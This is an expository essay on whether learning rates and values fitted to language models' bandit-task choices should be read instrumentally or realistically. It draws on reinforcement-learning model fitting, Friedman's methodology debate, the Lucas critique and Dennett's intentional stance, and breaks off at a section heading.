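# As-If and Realist Readings of Cognitive Models Fitted to Language Models

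## Fitted cognitive models and two ways to read them

A cognitive model is a small set of equations that predicts what a person or an animal will do next from past experience. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used such models for decades to study learning and choice. They record a series of choices, adjust one or two constants in the equations until the predictions match the record as closely as possible, and report the constants. Since about 2023, researchers have done the same with large language models, the text-trained networks that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical finding is that a language model's learning rate was 0.3.

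There are two ways to read such a number. On an as-if reading, which philosophers call instrumentalism, 0.3 is a compact description of the choices that helps to predict more of them, but it gives no reason to think that anything inside the system corresponds to it. On a realist reading, the success of the equations is a reason to believe that the system has states and processes roughly like the ones they describe, such as an estimate of what each option is worth that the system corrects after each outcome. Two researchers can agree on the data and the quality of the fit and still disagree about which reading is right.

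### A learning rule and a choice rule

The usual setting is a bandit task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A participant repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward are unknown at the start and must be learned from the outcomes. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a widely used guide to the method, has a running example with two machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the participant plays 1,000 times.

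The standard model of how someone learns here is the Rescorla-Wagner model, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe conditioning. It gives each option an estimated value $V$. After the participant chooses an option and sees the reward $r$, the value of that option moves:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the rule adds to the estimate. In the plain version of the model, the unchosen option keeps its old value.

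Take a learning rate of 0.3, a starting value of 0.5, and three plays of one machine that pay 1, 0 and 1.

| Trial | Value before | Reward | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.65 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 + 0.3 × 0.545 = 0.6185 |

With a learning rate of 1, the value would equal the last outcome, and with a rate of 0, it would stay at 0.5.

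A value is not yet a choice. The model therefore needs a second part, and the usual one is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities. For two options A and B it comes down to

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss whatever the values are, and as $\beta$ grows the better option wins almost every time. Suppose the machine above is A, now worth 0.6185, and that B is still worth 0.5. With an inverse temperature of 5 the exponent is 5 × 0.1185 = 0.5925, and the probability of choosing A comes out at about 0.64.

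A system can also reach 0.6185 without going step by step. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, expand an update rule of this kind into a weighted sum of past rewards, in which older rewards count for less. In the example, the latest reward has weight 0.3, the one before it 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the first 0.147, while the starting value keeps a weight of 0.343. The sum is 0.3 + 0 + 0.147 + 0.1715 = 0.6185. A system could compute this directly from a list of outcomes, without keeping a running estimate, and this method is only one of several rival algorithms that yield the same values.

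### How researchers find the numbers

Researchers infer a learning rate from a participant's choices because they cannot observe it directly. The simplest method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values under which the model assigns the highest probability to those choices.

The example is small enough to fit the model by hand. Suppose the participant chose A on all three trials and again on a fourth, and the inverse temperature is fixed at 5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the model gives these four choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.68, 0.44 and 0.64. Their product, about 0.097, is the likelihood of the record. A learning rate of 0.1 gives a lower likelihood, 0.077, and a rate of 0.9 gives 0.047. But a rate of 0.5 gives 0.0974, against 0.0971 for 0.3, so four choices are too few to distinguish those two rates. This is one reason why experiments run to a hundred trials or more.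 In practice a computer searches over all the parameters together, and it adds the logarithms of the probabilities because the product of hundreds of them is too small to handle. Many researchers also include prior expectations about plausible parameter values, which pull the estimates away from extremes.

Comparing two models takes one more step, since a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the same data better. Wilson and Collins give the limiting case: a "model" with one parameter per choice fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The most common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

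$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $L$ the likelihood at the best-fitting values. The model with the lowest score is preferred. A version of the Rescorla-Wagner model has one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. Over 96 choices, the extra parameter adds ln 96, about 4.56 points, to the score, so the second rate lowers the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.28. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a six-point difference corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.95 for the one with the lower score.

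That probability covers only the models somebody thought to include, and Wilson and Collins point out that there are infinitely many others. Even among the listed models, the criterion can choose the wrong one. They simulated five models playing the two-machine task and fitted all five to each simulated record. When the simulated choices were noisy, the criterion picked the most complex model in only 30% of the cases where that model had produced the data. They also describe a case from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a reward learner in a task where the good and bad options swap places. A model that merely repeats its recent choices fitted the record better than one that reacts to wins and losses. But the repeating model ignores reward, so when the researchers ran it by itself, it could not produce the reversal that the learner had shown.

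For these reasons, careful studies add two checks. One is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate a learner with known parameters, fit the model to its choices and see whether the estimates match the known values. For the Rescorla-Wagner model with 1,000 trials they mostly do, most closely for inverse temperatures between 1 and 10. Beyond that range, behaviour hardly changes with the parameter, so the estimates are less accurate. The other check is to simulate the fitted model and compare its behaviour with the participant's. Neither check catches every error. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted common learning models to simulated behaviour that contained a factor the models left out. The fits could pass a range of standard tests even when the estimates of the included parameters were biased. A fitted learning rate of 0.3 can therefore be inaccurate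 even if it is meant only as a description.

### How a language model plays

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave a language model a slot-machine task in text. The prompt describes a gambler who visits four casinos 24 times each. Every casino has two machines, labelled with letters, that pay either half a dollar or nothing. Below the instructions, the prompt lists the previous visits, one per line, with the machine chosen and the amount it paid. It ends with a question about the next visit and an unfinished answer, "Machine", which the language model completes with a letter. A program then draws the reward, adds a line to the list and sends the longer prompt.

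The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, so any improvement from the first visit to the last comes from the growing list. This is in-context learning, a change of behaviour in response to the prompt alone, and it makes the comparison with people less direct than it looks. A person who has played twice has to carry something in memory to the third play, and a running value is a natural candidate. A language model gets the full history again at every choice. It could form a running estimate as it processes the list, since the internal activity at earlier lines is available when it processes later ones, but it could also do something different, such as count wins or copy the last rewarded letter.

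A language model's sampling temperature is a setting that the experimenter chooses, and it controls how randomly the model picks the next word. The inverse temperature is estimated from the model's choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, set sampling temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 and fitted an inverse temperature separately in each condition. The two quantities need not change together. At a sampling temperature of 0, the answer to a given prompt is in principle always the same, yet the fitted inverse temperature can still be low, because choices that the estimated values fail to predict also lower it.

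The word "participant" also changes meaning. Wang and colleagues ran each language model 200 times per condition, with 100 trials per run, and estimated a learning rate for every run. Unlike 200 people, who would each have their own brain, these runs share one set of weights and differ only in the rewards they happened to receive and in the randomness of sampling.

### Four claims in one number

Someone who reports a learning rate of 0.3 may be claiming any of four things, and researchers often switch between these claims in published papers without saying so.

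The weakest claim is a *summary claim*, such as that the Rescorla-Wagner model with a learning rate of 0.3 describes these choices well. Wilson and Collins list giving a "succinct summary" of a data set among the ordinary uses of fitted parameters, and an instrumentalist can accept such a claim without reservation. It can still be wrong, as the biased estimates of Nassar and Gold show.

To make a *disposition claim* is to say that 0.3 belongs to the participant and will turn up again on another day or in a similar task. Calling someone a fast learner is a claim of this kind. An as-if reader may make it too, since it is still about behaviour, but it is risky. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, note that average learning rates in similar groups of adults have ranged from 0.05 to 0.7, depending on the task and the exact form of the model.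 For a language model, one would also have to specify whether the disposition belongs to the network under any prompt or to the network together with one particular story about casinos.

The realist reading begins with a *state claim*, which holds that the system carries a latent variable, a quantity that the model posits and nobody observes directly, such as the current value of each machine. After the three trials above, some internal state of the system would correspond to 0.6185, and the system's choice would depend on that state. Wilson and Collins make this claim only conditionally, writing that latent variables should have some representation in the mind and brain "if we are to take the model seriously." Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, are unusually explicit about the step from behavior to internal states. They fitted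 a model of evidence-gathering to people and language models, stated that explanations of this sort "remain behavioral", and only then looked for the predicted quantities in the internal activity of an open-weight language model.

The *update claim* is the strongest: the system itself multiplies the difference between reward and expectation by 0.3 and adds the result to the old value. A system could carry the value without updating it this way, for instance by recalculating it from the whole list at each choice. Eckstein and colleagues argue that a good fit implies that participants could have used the algorithm, but that we cannot infer that they did, because an infinite number of other algorithms would fit equally well.

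Each of these claims is bolder than the last, but a bolder claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A network might compute real prediction errors in one task but have no stable learning rate across tasks, which would make the update claim true and the disposition claim false. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the claims next to it.

A single paper can mix weaker and stronger claims about what a fitted model shows. Schubert and colleagues say in their methods that the fitted values offer "a window into the behavior of the agent", which is a summary claim, but they call the agents belief updaters in their title. Wang and colleagues grant in their introduction that language models may not possess cognition in a biological sense, but write in their abstract that the fit "revealed the underlying strategies". It is hard to tell from either paper how much of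 the stronger language its authors would defend.

### Latent variables and parameters

The realist claims are about two kinds of quantity that deserve different treatment. In the worked example, the value went from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.455 and then 0.6185, while the learning rate stayed at 0.3. A system has to store a quantity that changes with each outcome and affects the next choice, or recompute it when needed, but it doesn't have to do either for a constant.

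A leaking bucket illustrates the difference. Suppose that each minute it loses 30% of its water and somebody pours a little in. The water level is a state of the bucket, and one can measure it with a ruler. The 30% depends on the size of the hole. It is real and affects how the level changes, but no part of the bucket stores the number. A computer program that carries out the same update as the bucket might well store 0.3 in a named memory cell.

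A learning rate in a brain or a network may be a consequence of how the connections are set. If so, a search for an internal signal that represents the learning rate could fail even if the update claim is true. Failing to find anything that tracks the trial-by-trial value would be much more damaging to a realist reading. Zhu and colleagues remark that researchers fit these models to recover both the parameters and the trial-by-trial values, but in practice are generally more interested in the values.

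The learning rate is a fixed parameter in some cognitive models and a latent variable in others, where it can rise and fall during a task, for example when rewards become unpredictable. A language model's weights are constant, but its effective learning rate might still depend on the prompt.

A realist should look for something that changes as the value changes, not for the literal number 0.6185. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, the reward sensitivity $\beta$ multiplies the reward inside the update, whereas in the version above it multiplies the value inside the choice rule. Making that change in the worked example, and scaling the starting values to match, raises the machine's value to 5 × 0.6185, or about 3.09, but leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choices therefore determine the value only up to such changes of scale.

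### Marr's three levels

Most of this discussion uses vocabulary from the neuroscientist David Marr. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register does addition because addition fits our expectations about shopping: the order of the goods should not change the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The algorithmic level covers how the device does this, including a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure for combining them, such as carrying the one. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as wires or cogwheels. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register in quite different hardware, and many algorithms can produce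 the same sum.

The summary and disposition claims concern the relation between outcomes and choices, so they come closest to the "what" of Marr's computational level, but they do not supply the "why". Of the two parts of Marr's middle level, the state claim concerns the representation and the update claim concerns the algorithm. If the learning rate is built into the wiring, explaining how it gets its value belongs to the implementation level.

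Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models, with weights and artificial neurons at the bottom. At the top they start from the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, and show that it affects performance even on tasks where it should not matter. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This makes it harder to explain why a model chooses as it does in a bandit task. The prompt sets the goal of collecting coins, but initial training rewarded the network for continuing text plausibly, and the two goals may lead to different letter choices.

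Researchers disagree about the middle level. Ku and colleagues hold that careful behavioural experiments can uncover a language model's representations and processes from its patterns of error or similarity judgements, much as psychologists studied the mind before they could record from brains. Eckstein and colleagues regard models like Rescorla-Wagner as "fundamentally models of behavior, and not cognition". The disagreement is partly about what behavioural data are available. A hundred choices between two machines constrain an algorithm far less than experiments designed to make rival algorithms err in different ways, and most reported learning rates are estimated from the simpler kind of data.

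## As-if models in economics

Economists were arguing about as-if models decades before anyone fitted cognitive models to language models. In standard economic theory, firms maximise profit and consumers maximise utility, a number that ranks everything they could buy. In the 1940s Richard Lester and other economists asked business managers how they made decisions, and the answers did not resemble the theory. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 with the essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (reprinted 1966), which became the best-known defence of as-if models in economics.

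Friedman held that economists can test a theory only by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover. They should judge a theory of prices by prices, and what a manager thinks is no evidence against it. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, calls success at these predictions "narrow predictive success". Friedman's standard is more permissive than ordinary instrumentalism, which counts any false prediction about something observable against a theory. Friedman also wrote that if one hypothesis fits the available facts, infinitely many do, and that the choice among them rests partly on simplicity and on how much each one predicts.

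### Leaves, billiard players and firms

The essay's first example comes from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not. The air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases, so only the error in the predicted time can show whether assuming a vacuum is good enough. Friedman concludes that the important task is to specify where the formula works, and he counts that specification as part of the hypothesis.

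Friedman then considers the hypothesis that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. This correctly predicts that leaves will generally be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill. The example shows that a false story about goals can summarize a long list of rules in one sentence. But Friedman prefers another explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a wider theory that has survived more tests. The two explanations also make different predictions about what would happen if a gardener put up a screen on the south side overnight. Leaves that could move instantly would have left the shade by morning, but real leaves would not. Friedman says he does not know under which circumstances the as-if hypothesis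 holds.

In Friedman's example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel and could calculate from them instantly. Nobody believes that players do this. Friedman is confident in the hypothesis because he thinks a player who could not reach nearly the same result would not be an expert. The hypothesis therefore does not apply to beginners. It also does not predict which shots an expert will miss, because a perfect calculator would miss none. Predicting those misses requires some knowledge of how the player aims.

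Friedman's main concern is the profit-maximising firm. In theory, a firm expands its output until the revenue from one more unit has fallen to the cost of making it. Managers may say that they set prices by adding a margin to average cost, but Friedman gives this no more weight than a billiard player's remark that he "just figures it out". He trusts the theory because of selection. Whether habit, chance or something else drives a firm's decisions, the firm will prosper if the results come close to maximum profit and lose resources if they do not. Most of the firms that remain will therefore behave as if they maximise profit.

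Suppose that each unit costs $10 to make, and that sales fall by 3% whenever the price rises by 1%. The most profitable price is then $15, a mark-up of 50%. A firm that adds 50% because its founder always did will also charge $15. If the unit cost rises to $12, both the habitual firm and the calculating firm will charge $18, so the as-if theory correctly predicts a response that nobody had yet observed. But if customers become less sensitive to price, so that a 1% rise loses only 2% of sales, the most profitable price at a cost of $10 is $20, while the habitual firm still charges $15.

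Selection might eventually remove that firm, but only if competition is strong, a rival has found a better rule, and demand does not change again first. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki recalls the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 reply that if selection is the reason to believe in maximisation, economists ought to have a theory of selection. With such a theory, they could also predict when firms would not maximise. Evolution supplies a similar argument for as-if readings of the mind. The nearest counterpart for a language model is training on text, which gives little reason to expect the model to maximise slot-machine winnings.

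### What consistent choices establish

Economists also have a mathematical reason for talking about utility without psychology. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on observed choices alone, an approach now known as revealed preference. Someone who takes coffee when tea is also available reveals a preference for coffee. A representation theorem gives conditions on the choices, called axioms, under which some utility function reproduces every choice.

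Here are one person's choices from every menu of two or three drinks.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Coffee |
| Tea, water | Tea |
| Coffee, water | Coffee |
| Coffee, tea, water | Coffee |

If coffee has a utility of 3, tea 2 and water 1, the rule "take the highest" reproduces the table. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work equally well, since only their order matters. But if the third line showed the person taking water over coffee, no numbers would work, because coffee would need a higher number than tea, tea a higher number than water, and water a higher number than coffee. The claim that a utility function exists is therefore a claim about behaviour that can be false.

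Suppose a person chooses exactly one option from every menu drawn from a finite set. We can represent their choices as always picking the option with the highest number if they satisfy one axiom, that removing unchosen options never changes the choice. To assign the numbers, we offer the full menu, give the chosen option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the next highest number until no options are left. In any smaller menu, the option with the highest number was already chosen from a larger menu that included all the others, so by the axiom it is chosen again.

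In this proof, the economist assigns the numbers. The person could be consulting a card that reads "coffee; if there is none, tea; if there is none, water", or could have memorised the four lines of the table. Both procedures satisfy the axiom without involving a quantity of utility. The theorem establishes that a function with certain properties exists in the mathematical sense, but it does not describe how anyone arrives at the choices.

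Theorems about risky choices yield more informative numbers, but they don't establish the state claim, that something inside the chooser corresponds to those numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few axioms, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. One of the axioms is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. If an economist sets the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $100 at 1, and someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100, then $40 has a utility of 0.5 for that person. This figure summarises the person's choices on the economist's scale and supports new predictions, such as that the person will prefer a 60% chance of $100,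 with an expected utility of 0.6, to the $40. Like the value of 0.6185 in the slot-machine example, it can correctly describe behaviour even if the state claim is false.

### Which assumptions may be false

Samuelson attacked Friedman's essay at a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1963 and named its central thesis the "F-twist". *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a series of blog posts, reconstructs his argument. A theory's consequences are everything its assumptions imply, including the assumptions themselves, so a theory with a false assumption has at least one false consequence. Suppose a theory holds that managers calculate marginal costs and that prices therefore follow costs. Price data can support the claim about prices, but this doesn't support the claim about managers. Samuelson would keep only the claim the data support.

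The economist Stanley Wong objected in 1973 that a theory trimmed in this way merely restates what it was supposed to explain. He thought Samuelson and Friedman had both given up on asking why. The blog series adds that Samuelson's logic suits deductive theories better than statistical ones. Fitted cognitive models are statistical. They only assign higher probabilities to some choices than to others, so a single choice almost never refutes them.

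Friedman did not answer these criticisms. Hoyningen-Huene (2021) reports in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")* that Friedman adopted a policy of not replying to critics of the essay, and others have defended it.

Hausman's objection is compatible with Friedman's goal. Even if all we want from a calculating program is correct answers, there can still be a point in studying its algorithm. The algorithm would be irrelevant if we could check every possible calculation, but we want the program for sums that nobody has checked. Hausman has made the same point about a used car, which a sensible buyer will not judge by a test drive alone. The logic seems right to me. Someone who cares only about prediction still has a reason to examine how a model works whenever the predictions concern new conditions.

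Much of the dispute is about what "unrealistic" means. At the 1963 meeting the philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out that an assumption can be unrealistic because it leaves things out, because it is false, or because it describes an ideal case that nothing quite matches. Friedman defends unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes, but this only shows that every theory leaves things out. Mäki uses the wording of the courtroom oath to explain the difference. No theory can be the whole truth, but it can still be nothing but the truth about the part it covers. A theory that omits eye colour may therefore be entirely true about supply and demand, but a theory is false about its own subject if it assumes that traders make calculations they never make.

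Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three kinds of assumption, and a constant learning rate could be any of them. As a *negligibility assumption*, it means that the rate may drift during the task, but too little to affect the predictions. As a *domain assumption*, it restricts the model to tasks in which the rate is constant. As a *heuristic assumption*, it simplifies the first version of the model and is meant to be relaxed later. Musgrave argues that Friedman's dictum, that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions, is false of all three. A negligibility assumption, for example, is useful only if the factor is in fact negligible. Musgrave also suspects that under criticism a negligibility assumption tends to turn into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one, unnoticed. A modeller who first treats drift in the learning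 rate as too small to matter, then limits the model to stable tasks, and finally calls it a starting point has weakened the claim twice. Nurmi, in *F-twist, rationaalisuus ja poliittiset instituutiot*, reports that Nagel and Musgrave both found the F-twist too sweeping.

### Realist readings of Friedman

Mäki argues that Friedman's comparison between the vacuum and profit maximisation fails. Assuming a vacuum removes air resistance, which the law of falling bodies is not about. Profit maximisation is what the theory of the firm is about, so its counterpart in the physical case is gravity. A similar distinction applies to a model of learning from prediction errors. A realist can accept that the model ignores the participant's boredom, as the law ignores air resistance. But prediction errors are the counterpart of gravity, so a realist cannot accept the model if the participant has none.

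The phrase "as if" can obscure this difference. Mäki distinguishes the claim that things behave as if only certain real forces were at work from the claim that they behave as if certain forces were real. With the slot machines, a participant might choose as if only prediction errors affected its choices, or as if it had prediction errors. A realist can accept the first claim as an idealisation. The second is an as-if reading in the full sense, as with the leaves.

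Mäki finds enough realist material in Friedman's essay to reread it as a realist statement, though he admits that he is partly rewriting it, and he sets aside the example of the leaves. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman’s Stance*, relies more on Friedman's practice as an economist. Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the quantity of money drive business cycles. In 1963 they imagined that the production of dressmakers' pins predicted the cycle just as well. They said that no such evidence would persuade them of a pin theory, because pins are too small a part of the economy and nobody can think of how they could have such an effect. These are objections to the theory's assumptions, and Hoover concludes that Friedman was looking for true causal mechanisms.

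Hoyningen-Huene considers "realist or instrumentalist?" the wrong question to ask about the essay. A consistent instrumentalist cares only about predictions and so has no reason to praise unrealistic assumptions, while a realist can at best tolerate them. He also notes that someone can be a realist about science in general and an instrumentalist about one particular theory. Researchers who fit models to language models can likewise combine the two views, for example by reading a value estimate realistically and a learning rate as a summary.

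The pin example is good evidence about how Friedman worked. It does less to change what his essay allows, because economists mostly read the essay as permission to ignore false assumptions, and the leaf and billiard passages do allow this.

### Whether psychology bears on economic models

The argument resumed when economists took up brain imaging. In 2005 Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that neuroscience could replace as-if accounts of choice with the mechanisms behind it, many of them automatic or emotional. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that brain evidence cannot refute economic models, because those models make no assumptions and draw no conclusions about the brain. In their view, saying that someone maximises utility means that the person's choices are consistent, as in the table of drinks.

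If a model claims only that choices follow a certain pattern, Gul and Pesendorfer are right that a brain scan cannot contradict it. But economists use their models to predict new choices, and psychological evidence can help with that. In *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, Picchio distinguishes a strong thesis, that neuroscience should replace the concepts of economics, from a weak one, that psychological and neural data can be directly relevant to assessing an economic model. Even an instrumentalist should welcome the weak thesis, because such data might show in advance where a model will fail. Camerer has compared using such data to the development of the theory of the firm, which economists improved by studying the contracts and incentives inside firms they had previously treated as single units. Whether brains carry anything like a utility signal is a separate, empirical question.

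Behavioural economics aims to make economic models more psychologically realistic, but Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010) that its leading models are as-if models too. Their main example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory converts each outcome into a value, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size, and each probability into a weight. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. This is the arithmetic of expected utility with extra parameters. Those parameters improve the fit, but the improvement is not evidence that people multiply and add.

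Berg and Gigerenzer want models of the decision process itself. One candidate is the priority heuristic, which Gigerenzer proposed with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig in 2006. For gambles with only gains, it first compares the worst outcomes and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain. Otherwise it next compares the chances of the worst outcomes. In a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, the worst outcomes are $3,000 and nothing. They differ by more than $400, a tenth of the largest gain, so the heuristic selects the certain $3,000 without using the 80%. Prospect theory, with its usual parameter values, also predicts the certain $3,000.

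The choice therefore cannot separate the two models, but the order in which people look up the information might. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen (2008) recorded which amounts and probabilities people uncovered on a screen, and found patterns that the priority heuristic does not predict. The heuristic may well be wrong, but it at least includes a claim about process that such data could count against. A heuristic that researchers test only on choices is in the same position as prospect theory, however psychological its steps sound.

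### When a policy changes the fitted relation

Hausman notes that instrumentalists tend to conflate two uses of a theory, which are to predict things, as people do with a barometer, and to change them, as people do with a hammer. The barometer's kind of prediction needs only a stable correlation, but control needs knowledge of causes. His example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment had been lower in years when inflation was higher. On the usual account, policymakers in the 1960s took it to mean that they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, although Picchio notes that some historians dispute this.

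In a 1968 address, Friedman rejected the idea that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. He argued that inflation lowers unemployment only while it takes people by surprise. Workers accept jobs at wages that look good at the old prices, and demand more once they notice what their wages will buy. Robert Lucas generalised the point in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. People's behaviour depends on what they expect a government to do, so a relation that economists fitted under one policy may fail under another.

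A made-up economy shows the mechanism. Let unemployment $u$, in per cent, depend on inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For years inflation varies between 1% and 3%, and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 5.5% when inflation is 1%, 5% when it is 2%, and 4.5% when it is 3%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations fits a straight line and gets $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, with no error. The government then raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there.

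| Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 6% | 3% | 5% |

At first the policy works as the line predicts. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation is three times its old average. The fitted constant of 6 was 5 + 0.5 × 2, where 2 was the old expected inflation rate. Under the new policy it becomes 5 + 0.5 × 6, or 8. The slope stays at −0.5 only because the example assumes it is constant. In earlier work Lucas had argued that the slope can change too, since people who are used to wild swings in prices respond less to each one.

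More data from the old period would not have exposed the problem, because the line fitted that period perfectly. Picchio points out that a defender of the Phillips curve could have quoted Friedman's own essay against him, arguing that because the curve predicts well, it doesn't matter whether its assumption of fixed expectations is realistic. But Friedman's attention to what workers believe led him to expect that inflation and unemployment could rise together, as they did in the recession of 1973 to 1975.

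However, the critique does not prove realism. Economists responded to it with models of a single representative household that solves an optimisation problem using detailed knowledge of government policy. This household is no more realistic than the billiard player who calculates his shots. A parameter is trustworthy under an intervention if the intervention leaves it unchanged, whether or not anything in the system computes it. Knowing the mechanism helps because it gives a reason, before the intervention, to expect one parameter to stay constant and another to change.

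The same test applies to a learning rate of 0.3. Suppose a researcher estimates it on machines with steady payouts, then makes the good and bad machines swap places every ten plays. If a participant starts to weigh recent outcomes more heavily, their learning rate will rise, and predictions based on 0.3 will fail just as the fitted line's did. For a language model, rewriting the casino story in the prompt is also an intervention. The researcher has to estimate the rate again after each kind of change to find out whether it stays the same. Human learning rates vary so much between tasks that it would be unwise to assume it will.

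## The intentional stance and belief in language models

Philosophers have had a similar argument about beliefs. People constantly predict what others will do by assuming that they have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because she assumes that the approaching driver has seen the red light and does not want to hit anyone. These predictions are usually right, but that does not settle whether anything in the driver's head corresponds to the belief. Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs are real even if nothing in the head matches them one by one, and much of the debate about belief in language models starts from this view.

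### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, which is how a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* ignores the make-up and assumes the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock is full of liquid helium. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its experience, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

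In chess, for example, a typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. An opponent who assumes that a program wants to win can rule out the rest without seeing its code. The opponent will sometimes be wrong, since no program is perfectly rational.

One can take all three stances towards a language model. Working through the network's arithmetic step by step comes close to the physical stance. The design stance starts from the fact that developers trained the network to continue text, and it sometimes gives better predictions than the intentional stance. For instance, GPT-4 counts 30 letters more accurately than 29. This would be strange in a rational agent that wants to count letters, but it is unsurprising given GPT-4's training text.

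For Dennett, a believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and there is nothing more to being one. Used loosely, the stance fits everything. Dennett's example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power, since we already knew that it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

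### The program that wanted its queen out

Dennett's best-known example is a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces in order, starting with the least valuable, and go on to the next piece whenever it finds no sufficiently aggressive move. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so it would reach the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be weak, so good opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, the goal is really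 the opponent's. The program might also contain an instruction to move the queen early, and carry it out without representing the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

The designer's remark predicts the same thing in all these cases as long as the program plays strong opponents. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home, while the one with the built-in instruction would still bring it out. So the remark can summarize past games well without indicating how far it will hold in new ones.

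Cummins concludes that carrying out a rule is different from believing it. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence. A chess program's record of where the pieces stand could meet this standard, but a built-in instruction about the queen does not. By the same standard, a learner with a built-in learning rate of 0.3 has no belief about learning rates, even if its estimate of a slot machine's value counts as a belief.

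### When a pattern is real

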